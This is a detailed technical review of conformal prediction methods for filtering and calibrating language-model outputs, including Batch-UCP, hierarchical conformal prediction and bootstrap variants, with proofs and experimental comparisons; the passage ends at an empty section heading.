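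They tested the method on eight categories of text, such as biographies, cities and inventions, with 300 answers in each and a coverage target of 80%. For Mistral 7B, a single threshold gave coverage from 73% on landmarks to 86% on inventions. With the rescaled scores, coverage in every category was between 79% and 82%, and the average deviation from the target fell from 3.60 to 0.87 percentage points. Using a separate threshold for each known category reduced the deviation further, to 0.33 points. Rescaling hardly changed the average number of claims kept per answer, which was 3.73 instead of 3.66, and the filter still removed 82% of the correct claims. With rescaling, coverage within each category also varied more from one random split of the data to the next.

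Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply the quantile regression of Cherian and colleagues to whole sampled responses. They again want a set that contains at least one correct response, but they use a looser threshold for harder questions. They measure difficulty by how poorly a separate model rates the responses on average. They tested the method on GSM8K school mathematics problems, with five responses per question and a coverage target of 95%. Compared with a single threshold, it raised coverage on the worst-covered fifth of the questions from 79.9% to 88.5% and reduced the average set size from 4.73 responses to 2.35.

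The new threshold seems to explain only the better coverage on hard questions. The smaller sets come mainly from an extra rule that drops any response sampled after the best-rated one. A version without this rule, and with a small safety margin, had almost the same coverage on the worst group but returned 4.59 responses on average. On trivia questions, the version with the rule covered only 76.2%, below the 80% target. On GSM8K, the simpler baseline of returning just the best-rated response was right 96.4% of the time overall and 86.5% on the worst group, which leaves little reason to return a set.

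### Claims that rest on other claims

In the work on biographies and medical answers, the filter evaluates each claim separately. Statistical dependence between claims does not invalidate the guarantee, because each data point is a whole answer. Logical dependence can still cause a problem, because the filter may delete a claim that another claim relies on. For example, the usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational derives "p² is even" from "p² = 2q²". If the filter deletes "p² = 2q²" and keeps "p² is even", the remaining claim has no support.

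Mistakes also spread from one step to the next. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) give an example about a boy with 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards. He loses eight water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the model must find what percentage of his cards are now water cards. It correctly calculated that he started with 90 cards and had 32 water cards left. It then added 14 to 90 without subtracting the eight lost cards, getting 104 instead of 96. A separate model gave this step an error risk of 0.473, above the calibrated threshold of 0.156. The later steps, which divided 32 by 104 to get 31%, all had risks below 0.05, probably because their arithmetic was right.

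A filter that judged each step separately at this threshold would delete the wrong total but keep the wrong answer. If the calibration labels counted such answers as false, the threshold would have to be so strict that the filter would delete most of every solution.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a method that filters claims together with the claims they rest on. A language model builds a graph in which each claim points to those that follow from it. At each cut-off, the filter deletes the claims that are too risky and everything that depends on them. An answer counts as correct only if every remaining claim is true and follows from other remaining claims or from the question. Calibration uses this stricter definition of correctness but is otherwise unchanged.

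The stricter definition makes it harder to keep much of the answer. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that the original method, with a score based on how often a claim recurs across samples, removes up to 60% of true claims at strict error levels. They train a better score through the calibration step, as Cherian and colleagues did, but the graph complicates this because deleting one claim can trigger the deletion of others. They therefore give every claim a probability of being kept and combine it with the probabilities of the claims it rests on, using a weighted geometric mean. If any supporting claim's probability is close to zero, the result is too. They use this smooth version only for training. The deployed system uses the original filter with the new score, so the guarantee is unchanged.

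The score is a weighted sum of up to 30 features, such as how often a claim recurs, where it appears in the solution and how many other claims connect to it. On 202 competition problems with solutions by GPT-5-mini, the trained score at an alpha of 0.03 kept an average of 1.76 claims per problem instead of 0.73, a gain of 141%. A typical solution had 7.3 claims, so the filter still removed about three-quarters of them. With alpha between 0.05 and 0.08, the gain was 60% to 105%. With alpha at 0.02 or below, the filter removed every claim. On FELM, a set of problems with shorter chains of reasoning, the trained score met the coverage target at nine of ten error levels and kept more claims than the original score at six of those nine.

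The gain comes from solutions like one that used Vieta's formulas, a technique the model rarely chose when it solved the problem again. All 12 of the solution's claims were correct, but the original score treated the key steps as doubtful because they did not recur, and the filter removed all 12. The trained score kept nine. Training through the calibration step was essential. A standard classifier trained on the same features to predict which claims were correct kept almost no claims at strict levels, probably because the threshold depends on a few convincing errors and very little on average accuracy.

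The method improves retention but not coverage within groups. Its results may also somewhat overstate how well it works. On the competition problems, the most influential feature was how well a claim is connected in the graph. Annotators had checked those graphs and treated entirely wrong solutions as incoherent, which affected this feature. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the score may work less well on reasoning that is neatly structured but wrong.

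CROP, a method from Cheung and colleagues, uses the order of the steps and needs no graph. It keeps the steps before the first one whose risk exceeds the threshold and withholds the rest. Keeping more steps can add an error but never remove one, so the rule of conformal risk control applies directly. The probability that the retained steps contain an error, as the annotators define it, is at most alpha. In the card example, CROP kept the first two steps, and a second model that continued from there reached the correct answer of 33%.

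With alpha at 0.05, CROP kept 81.6% of the steps on GSM8K, while a calibrated filter that accepts or rejects whole solutions kept 77.9%. On a set of arithmetic problems, the figures were 97.2% and 95.8%. Cheung and colleagues then gave the retained steps to four models to complete. CROP led to more correct answers than the best of three alternatives in five of eight combinations of model and dataset. The alternatives were the question alone, the full solution, and the output of the all-or-nothing filter. The largest gain was 5.5 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on both datasets, possibly because a model from the same family had written the original solutions and Llama 3.1 8B tended to repeat their mistakes.

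The benefit of the retained steps depends on where they end. Among solutions that were originally wrong, stopping at or before the first error raised accuracy by nearly six points over giving the model only the question. If the retained steps included an error, accuracy was 20 points lower than with the question alone. This remains a risk because the guarantee is only marginal, and errors got through more often in the longest solutions and on the hardest problems. CROP keeps more reasoning than an all-or-nothing filter, but it does not equalize coverage across groups.

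### Filtering answers based on retrieved documents

Many deployed systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for relevant documents and give them to the model along with the question. The documents reduce errors but provide no guarantee, so adding a conformal filter seems natural. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this combination on biographies, mathematics problems and questions from Google searches. They assumed that the search always succeeds, so every question came with a text from which the model could work out the answer.

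Most earlier work reported the share of answers with no false claim, which counts empty answers as successes. Chen and colleagues added four measures of usefulness:

- the share of answers that keep at least one claim;
- the share of these non-empty answers that contain no false claim;
- the share of filtered answers with enough correct information to answer the question;
- the same share among answers that had enough information before filtering, which isolates the damage done by the filter.

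The share of non-empty answers that are free of false claims can be much lower than the official guarantee. Suppose a filter meets a 90% target but leaves 60% of answers empty. Empty answers count toward the target because they contain no false claims. Of every 100 answers, 60 are empty and only 30 of the other 40 are free of false claims, so a reader who receives any text can rely on it 75% of the time.

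Chen and colleagues found that, at strict error levels, many answers became empty or uninformative, and none of the scores they tried kept a large share of the true claims. The filter can only delete claims, so it can't add a fact that the model left out.

Larger models did not reliably give better scores. When Qwen3 models rated the claims, the 0.6-billion-parameter version did as well as the 32-billion one. Asking for a number instead of a yes or no, averaging several ratings and showing the rating model the source text all helped, while asking it to reason first made no consistent difference. On biographies, a small model that checks whether the source text implies a claim matched or beat the large models' ratings. Chen and colleagues report that the small model needs over 100 times less computation. By their own estimates, it needs about 30 times less than a single rating by gpt-oss-20b,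 so the larger figure probably reflects the averaging of five ratings.

They also tested what happens when the calibration data differ from the data in use. They filtered a small open model's answers with a threshold calibrated on 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 answers. The share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially at strict levels and most of all in mathematics. Calibrating on 50 of the small model's own answers worked better. Some of the scores that check claims against the source text seemed to withstand the change, but only by deleting far more true claims, and they were less robust with other models. Noh and colleagues saw a similar failure when they calibrated MACI on easy medical questions and tested it on hard ones. With a target of 80%, coverage fell to between 65% and 77%, depending on the group.

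In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. They used only false claims that a language model accepted as something it might have written itself, which made the test demanding. The share of answers without a false claim dropped sharply as they replaced more claims. Adding false claims to the calibration answers as well brought the share back to the target, provided the calibration answers contained at least about as many as the test answers. With 10% replaced in calibration and 25% in the test, the share stayed far below the target. Even when the percentages matched, many more answers came back empty, because the scores did not separate the planted claims from the true ones and the threshold had to remove both.

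## Calibrating on batches of responses without reference answers

Building a set that contains a correct answer, or deleting false claims, requires someone to judge the calibration responses, which many users can't do. A company that uses a model through a paid service may have thousands of logged queries and no reference answers, but it can sample several responses to each query and measure how unusual each one is. Pang and colleagues use such measurements to build a filter that accepts a new response with probability at least 1 − α, provided the response comes from the same model, with the same prompt and sampling settings, and answers the same kind of query.

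The filter checks whether a response is typical, not whether it is true. Its guarantee limits how often it rejects ordinary responses, but not how many wrong responses it accepts. Even a filter that accepts everything satisfies this guarantee. The repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied look typical, so the filter can accept them.

*BaseCal* (2026) addresses this weakness with a score that needs no labels and doesn't rely on agreement. It uses the probability that the base model (the model before its training as an assistant) gives to the assistant's response. In all three model families tested, the base models were better calibrated on free-text questions. A filter could use this score instead, but without labels its guarantee would still cover only how often it accepts ordinary responses.

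### Why the responses can't simply be pooled

Suppose a user samples 20 responses to each of five queries and scores all 100. With alpha at 0.1, split conformal prediction would set the threshold at the 91st smallest score. This threshold would be correct if the new score were exchangeable with the other 100, but responses to the same query resemble each other. If the model is uncertain about a query, most of its responses will score high.

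In the extreme case, all 20 responses to a query have the same score. The 100 scores then take only five different values, and the 91st smallest is the largest of the five. A new query's score is at or below it with probability 5/6, or 83%, which is below the 90% target. Sampling 1,000 responses to each query would not help, because the scores would still take only five values.

Statisticians have the same problem with repeated measurements on patients or with pupils from the same classroom. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) distinguishes between predicting an observation from a new group and predicting another observation from a group already in the data. For a language model, each query is a group, and a deployed filter usually receives new queries.

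The solution is to treat all the responses to one query as a batch and to assume exchangeability at two levels. Write B₁, …, B_J for the calibration batches and B_{J+1} for the new one, each with I responses. Batch exchangeability requires that:

- the joint distribution of the J + 1 batches stays the same if the batches change places;
- it also stays the same if the responses within any batch change places.

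Pang and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the batches are independent draws from one distribution, but their proof needs only these two conditions.

Common ways of sampling can break the second condition. Some systems show the user a response generated at the lowest temperature, where the model picks the most likely token at each step, and sample others at a higher temperature to check it. The displayed response is then not interchangeable with the rest. Responses are also not interchangeable if the model writes them one after another in a single conversation, so that each depends on the earlier ones. The first condition fails if the calibration queries are 19 rewordings of one question and the new query is about something else.

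### Batch-UCP

Pang and colleagues call their method batch unsupervised conformal prediction, or Batch-UCP. It has five steps:

1. Sample I responses to each of J calibration queries.
2. Score each response against the other I − 1 responses in its batch, for example with the Gram-matrix score. The score must have an upper limit and must not depend on the order of the other responses.
3. Pool all J × I scores.
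4. Set the threshold q at the quantile of the pooled scores with level

$$1-\frac{(J+1)\alpha-1}{J}=\frac{(J+1)(1-\alpha)}{J}.$$

If this level is above 1, accept everything.
5. For a new query, sample I − 1 companion responses, score the response being tested against them, and accept it if its score is at most q.

With 19 queries, 20 responses to each and alpha at 0.1, there are 380 pooled scores and the quantile level is 20 × 0.9/19, or 0.947. The threshold is therefore the 360th smallest score. It rejects 20 calibration responses, the number in one batch. These may all come from one query or be spread over many.

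The batches must be the same size in calibration and in use, because Gram-matrix scores from batches of different sizes are not comparable.

### Why the acceptance rate holds

The proof treats each batch as a single data point and applies conformal risk control. Let Rⱼᵢ be the score of response i in batch j, and let the loss of batch j at threshold λ be the share of its responses that the filter would reject:

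$$L_j(\lambda)=\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathbf 1\{R_{ji}>\lambda\}.$$

This loss lies between 0 and 1, never rises as λ grows, takes its lower value at each jump and is 0 at the highest possible score. It therefore meets all the conditions that Angelopoulos and colleagues set. Their rule chooses the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{J}{J+1}\,\bar L_J(\lambda)+\frac1{J+1}\le\alpha,
\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad
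\bar L_J(\lambda)\le\frac{(J+1)\alpha-1}{J}.$$

Since the batches are the same size, the average loss L̄_J(λ) is the share of all pooled scores above λ. The rule therefore gives exactly the threshold q in step 4.

Conformal risk control guarantees that the expected loss of the new batch at q is at most α. In other words, if we scored all I responses to the new query, the filter would reject a share of at most α on average. We want a statement about one particular response. The threshold depends only on the calibration batches, so shuffling the new batch leaves it unchanged. By the second exchangeability condition, every response in the new batch then has the same probability of rejection, and this must equal the expected share:

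$$P(R_{J+1,I}>q)=E[L_{J+1}(q)]\le\alpha .$$

A loss of 1 for the new batch would mean the filter rejects every response to the new query. The rule adds 1/(J + 1) to allow for this worst case, so the correction depends on the number of queries, not the number of responses.

### The same rule in hierarchical conformal prediction

Batch-UCP's threshold rule had already appeared in work on grouped data. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, call the two-level assumption hierarchical exchangeability, and their method is hierarchical conformal prediction, or HCP. It gives every calibration group a total weight of 1/(J + 1), divided equally among the group's scores. The remaining 1/(J + 1) goes to an infinite score that stands in for the unseen new group. If group j has Nⱼ scores, the threshold is the smallest t for which

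$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{N_j}\frac{\mathbf 1\{R_{ji}\le t\}}{(J+1)N_j}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

Set every Nⱼ to I and multiply both sides by (J + 1)/J:

$$\frac1{JI}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathbf 1\{R_{ji}\le t\}\ \ge\ \frac{(J+1)(1-\alpha)}{J}.$$

The left-hand side is the share of pooled scores at or below t, so t is the quantile that Batch-UCP uses.

Lee and colleagues fit their score function on separate groups and then keep it fixed, whereas the Batch-UCP score of a response depends on the rest of its batch. Their theorem still applies if we treat each batch's list of I scores as the data. The scores are themselves hierarchically exchangeable, because swapping two batches swaps their lists, and swapping two responses within a batch swaps their scores within the list.

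This connection supplies something that the theorem of Pang and colleagues lacks, an upper bound on acceptance. If no two scores from different queries are equal, then

$$1-\alpha\le P(\text{accept})\le 1-\alpha+\frac{2}{J+1}.$$

Short factual answers can break the condition on ties. When a model repeats an answer word for word, every response in the batch has a Gram-matrix score of 0, and this may happen on many queries. The lower bound still holds, but the filter may accept more than the upper bound allows.

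HCP also handles batches of unequal size, which occur when some calls to a model fail, by giving each query the same total weight however many responses it has. The guarantee then holds only if the new batch's size arises in the same way as the others'.

### The number of queries is the effective sample size

The quantile level contains J but not I. The table shows the effect at an alpha of 0.1 with 20 responses per query. The third and fourth columns give the acceptance rate in two extreme cases, one where all responses to a query have the same score and one where the scores are independent of each other and of the query.

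| Queries | Quantile level | Accepted if a query's scores are identical | Accepted if the query makes no difference | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Above 1 | 100% | 100% | None |
| 9 | 1 (largest score) | 90% | 99.4% | None |
| 19 | 0.947 | 90% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 99 | 0.909 | 90% | 90.9% | 92% |
| 999 | 0.901 | 90% | 90.1% | 90.2% |

With eight queries, the filter accepts every response, even if the user samples 1,000 responses to each query. With nine, it can at most reject responses more unusual than every one in the calibration data. Pang and colleagues give two versions of the algorithm, which differ with nine queries. The formal version uses the largest pooled score as its threshold, while the shorter one accepts everything. Both satisfy the guarantee. With 19 queries, even two responses to each are enough to set a threshold below the largest score.

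Without a correction for the number of queries, coverage can fall below the target when there are few queries. Lee and colleagues show that taking the 90th percentile of the pooled scores lowers the guarantee to (1 − α)J/(J + 1) for J queries, which is 85.5% for 19 queries. When Dunn and colleagues tried this uncorrected method on simulated data with 100 observations per group, coverage was below the 90% target with up to about 35 groups, or 3,500 observations.

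Another option is to draw one response at random from each batch and apply ordinary split conformal prediction to those J scores. These scores are exchangeable with the new score, so with nine queries and no ties the filter accepts exactly 90% of new responses. Batch-UCP could accept over 99%, because its threshold is the largest of 180 scores instead of the largest of nine. But drawing one response per batch makes the threshold depend heavily on which responses are drawn. Dunn and colleagues repeated the draw 1,000 times on one simulated dataset with 100 groups, and the lower end of the 90% interval ranged from −3.6 to −1.7.

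Lee and colleagues compared the options in a simulation with a target coverage of 80%. With ten calibration groups of two observations, HCP covered 85.5%, uncorrected pooling 76.6% and one observation per group 81.8%, and HCP's intervals were about 12% wider than those from one observation per group. With 50 groups of five, HCP, uncorrected pooling and one observation per group covered 81.3%, 79.5% and 80.5% respectively, and HCP's intervals were as narrow as those from one observation per group. The case for pooling is therefore strongest with at least several dozen queries. With only ten or so, using one response per query may give a filter that is more useful on average but less stable.

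Extra responses to a query still help in two ways. Each response can be compared with more others, and the threshold varies less from one calibration set to another. The second benefit levels off quickly. Suppose two responses to the same query have a correlation of 0.5 in whether they exceed the threshold. By the usual formula for clustered samples, 20 responses to one query then provide as much information about the overall rejection rate as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent responses, and adding more can never raise that figure above 2.

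Lee and colleagues leave open how best to divide a budget between groups and repeats. For a filter on a language model, a further reason to prefer many queries with small batches is that every new query needs I − 1 companion responses, so larger batches add computation to each query the filter handles.

### Calibrating within one query

A user who cares about one query can calibrate on responses to that query alone, a version Pang and colleagues call Split-UCP. Suppose the user samples 38 responses and divides them at random into two groups of 19. The first group serves as a reference, and each response in the second group gets a score against it. With alpha at 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest of these 19 scores. The filter scores a new response against the same reference group and accepts it if the score is at or below the threshold. Once the reference group is fixed, the 19 scores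 and the new one are exchangeable, so the usual rank argument applies. A finite threshold at this alpha needs at least nine scored responses besides the reference group.

This guarantee is stronger than Batch-UCP's because it holds for each query separately. It can do so because all the calibration data come from that query.

However, the stronger guarantee may produce a less useful filter. If scores rarely tie, Split-UCP rejects about one response in ten on every query, even when the responses differ only in wording. Batch-UCP applies one threshold to all queries, so most of its rejections fall on queries with scattered responses. On the insurer's help desk, where all ten responses agreed on 90 of the 100 questions, Split-UCP would keep rejecting harmless variations on those 90. Nearly all of Batch-UCP's rejections could fall on the other ten questions.

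Full conformal prediction, the older version of the method, is also practical here if the response to be judged already exists. Pang and colleagues reject it as inefficient because it has to search through possible responses, but judging a single response requires no search. The user adds the new response to the existing ones, without setting any aside as references, and scores each response against the rest. The user then rejects the new response if fewer than 10% of the scores, including its own, are at least as high as its own. With 20 responses in total, this rejects the new one only if it has the highest score, so at least 95% of ordinary responses are accepted.

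### Combining both sources of data

Batch-UCP uses the new query's other responses as companions, but doesn't use their scores to set the threshold. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to include them. The method uses the first few observations in each group to adapt the score to that group, and calibrates on the rest, including those already seen from the new group. The infinite score then represents only the part of the new group that is still unseen. Since the new group's final size may be unknown, the method uses the size of a randomly chosen calibration group in its place and drops that group from the calibration.

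Suppose, for example, that there are eight calibration queries with 20 responses each, and a new query with 19 responses already sampled. Nine responses in each batch serve as the reference, leaving 11 to score. After one calibration batch drops out, the other seven and the new batch each have a weight of 1/8. Only one of the new batch's 11 scores is unknown. It is treated as infinite and has a weight of 1/88, or about 1.1%, which is well below alpha. The threshold is therefore finite, whereas Batch-UCP would accept everything. Mallick and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and census incomes, so its value for text is still unknown.

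### Limiting how unevenly rejections fall

Batch-UCP's guarantee is marginal, so rejections may be concentrated on a few queries. Let a(x) be the rejection rate for query x, given the calibration data. The guarantee bounds the average of a(x) by α. With α = 0.1, the filter could therefore reject half of the responses on 20% of queries.

For repeated measurements, Lee and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, which they call second-moment coverage:

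$$E[a(X)^2]\le\alpha^2 .$$

Squaring penalises high rejection rates more heavily. The filter now rejects more than half of the responses on at most (0.1/0.5)², or 4%, of queries.

HCP² works with pairs of responses. If a filter rejects a response to a given query with probability p, it rejects two independent responses to that query with probability p². Both are rejected exactly when the smaller of their scores is above the threshold. HCP² therefore takes the smaller score from every pair within each batch, pools these values and applies the HCP rule with α² in place of α. At α = 0.1, the target is 99%, so a finite threshold requires at least 99 queries instead of nine.

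HCP² does not apply directly to Batch-UCP's scores because it requires the scores within a batch to be independent given the query, and each response in a batch affects the other responses' scores. Setting aside part of every batch as a reference and scoring the rest against it would restore independence if the model samples its responses separately.

How much wider the HCP² intervals are depends on how much the scores vary from query to query. Lee and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated chaotic system that serves as a simple model of weather. HCP² gave intervals only 6% wider than HCP did for forecasts of the near future, but more than twice as wide for a later time, when some starting conditions were much harder to predict from than others. Language-model queries probably resemble the second case, since a model's answers to some queries are almost unanimous and its answers to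 others vary widely. A threshold that limits rejections on the queries with varied answers would have to be much looser, so a user who wants the filter to flag exactly those queries is better served by the marginal guarantee.

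## Adding bootstrap resampling to the calibration

Batch-UCP's threshold depends on which queries the user happened to calibrate on. Pang and colleagues try to make it more stable with their second method, batch bootstrap unsupervised conformal prediction (BB-UCP), which adds a bootstrap step to Batch-UCP. After scoring the I responses to each of the J calibration queries, the user randomly draws K scores with replacement from each batch's I scores. The user then pools the J × K resampled scores and takes their quantile at the same level as before, (J + 1)(1 − α)/J.

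With 19 queries, alpha = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the pool contains 19,000 numbers and the threshold is the 18,000th smallest. The bootstrap step uses only existing scores, so the model generates no additional responses.

BB-UCP doesn't use the bootstrap to estimate how much a statistic varies. The resampled scores simply replace the original ones as calibration data.

### Why the guarantee survives

The threshold now comes from resampled scores, while the new response has an ordinary score. Pang and colleagues bridge this gap by imagining the same resampling in the new batch:

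1. Suppose we also drew K scores with replacement from the new batch's I scores. Nobody has to do this in practice.
2. The threshold q depends only on the other batches, and the responses within the new batch are exchangeable. Each imagined draw therefore exceeds q with the same probability as the new response's own score.
3. We now have J + 1 lists of K scores, all made in the same way. The proof for Batch-UCP applies to these lists, with K in place of I, so the expected share of the new list above q is at most α.

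In symbols, with S for the resampled scores,

$$P(R_{J+1,I}>q)=E\!\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\{S_{J+1,k}>q\}\right]\le\alpha .$$

This works for any K. With K = 1, BB-UCP is the same as calibrating on one randomly drawn response per query, which is valid but unstable.

### More resamples bring back the original threshold

At the other extreme, with very many draws, BB-UCP turns into Batch-UCP. For a fixed threshold t, let pⱼ be the share of batch j's scores above t. The share of all resampled scores above t then has

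$$\text{mean}=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}p_j,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{J^2K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}p_j(1-p_j).$$

The mean is the share that Batch-UCP computes directly from the original scores. The variance comes from the random draws and shrinks to zero as K grows, so the threshold settles on Batch-UCP's threshold or the next score above it. Resampling adds no information because it only draws scores already in the pool.

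With few draws, the noise is noticeable. In the example with 19 queries and 20 responses to each, 20 of the 380 scores are above Batch-UCP's threshold. If those 20 are spread evenly over the queries and K is 20, the number of resampled scores above that threshold has a standard deviation of about 4. One run might have 16 and another 24, so two users with the same data would get different thresholds.

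If all 20 high scores come from a single query, the resampled pool also always has exactly 20 scores above that threshold. Each batch supplies K of the J × K resampled scores, just as it supplied I of the J × I original ones, so the bootstrap can't reduce the influence of unusual batches, contrary to what Pang and colleagues expect.

A formula in a companion paper supports this. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, apply conformal risk control to batches and average the losses within each batch using random weights instead of equal ones. Bootstrap draws are one way to produce such weights. For weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for random shares that add up to 1, the variance of a batch's weighted loss is

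$$\frac{E[\text{variance of the losses within a batch}]}{\kappa+1}+\text{variance of the plain batch averages},$$

where a larger κ means more nearly equal weights. For bootstrap draws, K takes the place of κ + 1. Equal weights leave only the second term, which reflects differences between queries. Random weights can only add to it.

Resampling usually adds little to the variance of the average loss. Suppose again that two responses to the same query have a correlation of 0.5 in whether they exceed the threshold. Drawing 20 scores from each batch of 20 then raises the variance by about 4.5%, and drawing 1,000 raises it by about 0.1%. Only more queries can reduce the larger term of the variance.

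Pang and colleagues nevertheless found more stable thresholds on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. The standard error of the threshold was moderately smaller with bootstrap draws than with standard conformal risk control, and smallest with Dirichlet weights. They attribute this to the random weights smoothing the loss, which otherwise moves in jumps. That may be part of the explanation, but the methods may also correct differently for unseen data. The batched methods add 1/(G + 1) for G batches. If the standard version counted every response as a separate data point, it added much less, and its threshold was in a different part of the score distribution. A comparison with equal weights on the same batches would separate the two effects.

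Resampling can also give every query equal weight when batches differ in size, but hierarchical conformal prediction already does this without random draws.

### Repeated subsampling

Dunn and colleagues had arrived at much the same procedure by a different route. To get a more stable result from drawing one observation per group, they repeated the draw B times and combined the results through p-values. For draw b, the p-value of a new observation with score s is

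$$P^{(b)}=\frac{1+\#\{\text{drawn scores at or above } s\}}{J+1}.$$

The method accepts the observation if the average of the B p-values is above α.

Twice the average of valid p-values is a valid p-value, but the average itself is not always valid. With this general result, Dunn and colleagues could guarantee coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% when α is 0.1. In practice, they found coverage close to 1 − α.

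Lee and colleagues closed the gap by writing out the average:

$$\bar P=\frac{1}{J+1}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf 1\{S_{jb}\ge s\}}{B(J+1)} .$$

Each group's B resampled scores have a total weight of 1/(J + 1), just as in hierarchical conformal prediction. Repeated subsampling is therefore that method applied to resampled groups, and its coverage is at least 1 − α. The factor of 2 allows for the worst possible dependence between p-values, which can't occur here because the draws treat all groups alike. The stronger guarantee also requires the group sizes to be exchangeable.

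For batches of equal size, this is BB-UCP with K = B, so Lee and colleagues proved the coverage of BB-UCP about two years before Pang and colleagues, who cite neither earlier paper. Lee and colleagues' upper bound on acceptance also applies to BB-UCP. Resampling creates many ties within a batch, but only ties between queries affect that bound.

A user can also skip the draws. As B grows, the average p-value approaches

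$$\frac{1}{J+1}\left(1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\text{share of batch } j \text{ scoring at or above } s\right).$$

With 19 queries and an alpha of 0.1, the filter rejects a response if these 19 shares total 1 or less. Lee and colleagues did not simulate repeated subsampling because, with many draws, it only approximates the method they were already testing.

### Resampling that saves work

The bootstrap is more useful in calibration when each resample produces a new model. Ensemble methods do this by fitting, say, 50 models to 50 resampled versions of the training data and averaging their predictions. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (Kim, Xu and Barber, 2020) shows how to put an interval around the averaged prediction without setting aside a calibration set.

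The interval requires each training example's prediction error from an ensemble trained without that example. A bootstrap resample of 1,000 examples leaves out any given example with a probability of about 37%, so about 18 of the 50 models are trained without it. The average of their predictions serves as the held-out prediction. This takes 50 fits, whereas refitting the whole ensemble without each of the 1,000 examples in turn would take 50,000.

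For a new input x, let μ₋ᵢ(x) be the prediction of the models that did not see example i, and let Rᵢ be their error on that example. The upper end of the interval is the kth smallest of the n sums μ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The lower end is the kth largest of the n differences μ₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ.

Kim and colleagues prove that their method has coverage of at least 1 − 2α, and they found coverage close to 1 − α on real data. Their theorem requires the number of models to be random, which is unusual. The resamples come from the training data, so they never include the new example, which is therefore treated differently from the others. To restore the symmetry, one can imagine drawing resamples from all n + 1 examples and discarding those that include the new one. The number of remaining resamples follows a binomial distribution, so Kim and colleagues draw the number of models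 from that distribution.

BB-UCP does not reduce computation in a comparable way. Its most computationally demanding steps are sampling and embedding the responses, and both come before the resampling. Batch-UCP needs exactly the same model calls as BB-UCP, although Pang and colleagues describe the bootstrap as a way to reduce computation. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap could suit a small model that predicts, for example, a numerical quality score for a language model's answers. Refitting the language model itself 50 times would take far too much computation.

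### Six test configurations

Pang and colleagues tested their methods on four question sets, ASQA, NQ-Open, AmbigQA and HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. They also repeated the AmbigQA test at a higher sampling temperature and the NQ-Open test with a different model. The high-temperature test had 40 questions and the others had 60 each. All the models date from 2023 or 2024.

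The researchers mixed noise into every batch, where it made up 25% to 40% of the responses. The noise included gibberish, off-topic text, invented citations, contradictions and floods of emoji. A small sentence encoder turned the responses into vectors for the Gram-matrix score.

Each response received a severity from 0 to 1 as a measure of quality. The severity is 1 minus the highest BERTScore between the opening of the response (at most 16 tokens) and any of several paraphrases of the reference answer. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing embeddings of their tokens. A severity of 0 means the response nearly paraphrases a reference answer.

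The last two columns of the table show results from the second experiment, averaged or summarised over five error levels with an average coverage target of 95%. The severity reduction is the median severity of the rejected responses minus that of the accepted ones.

| Configuration | Model | Temperature | Responses per question | Noise | Coverage | Median severity reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
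| ASQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3 | 150 | 25% | 95.53% | 0.091 |
| HotpotQA | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.2 | 100 | 40% | 95.11% | 0.067 |
| AmbigQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 150 | 25% | 95.55% | 0.072 |
| AmbigQA, high temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 150 | 25% | 95.79% | 0.051 |
| NQ-Open | GPT-4o mini | 0.1 | 16 | 33% | 88.98% | 0.209 |
| NQ-Open, different model | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 16 | 33% | 92.88% | 0.112 |

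Pang and colleagues list a target of 87.50% for the high-temperature configuration, but the 0.79-point gap they report between coverage and target implies a target of 95%.

### Experiment I: one query at a time

The first experiment compared BB-UCP with Split-UCP, which calibrates on responses to a single query. For each question, Pang and colleagues repeatedly split the responses into calibration and test sets. They report that both methods came close to the target coverage on ASQA, HotpotQA and both versions of AmbigQA. BB-UCP had higher coverage there, even though its threshold was lower on average. Its advantage was much smaller on the two NQ-Open configurations.

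On a single division of the data, a lower threshold can't give higher coverage if both methods use the same scores, because the higher threshold accepts every response that the lower one does. Over many divisions, however, one method can have both a lower average threshold and higher average coverage. If Split-UCP's threshold occasionally jumps very high, its average threshold rises a lot but its average coverage rises only slightly. A threshold averaged over many resamples would jump less.

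With a single calibration batch and an alpha of 0.1, the quantile level is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so BB-UCP as defined would accept everything. Pang and colleagues instead describe combining quantiles of resampled scores from the one batch. The theorem for BB-UCP therefore doesn't cover the experiment, though the experiment may still show a real benefit from smoothing.

This experiment uses only Split-UCP as a baseline, and the next reports BB-UCP alone. Neither compares BB-UCP with Batch-UCP, so neither isolates the effect of resampling across queries. That would take two runs on the same batches and scores, one with resampling and one without.

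### Experiment II: new queries

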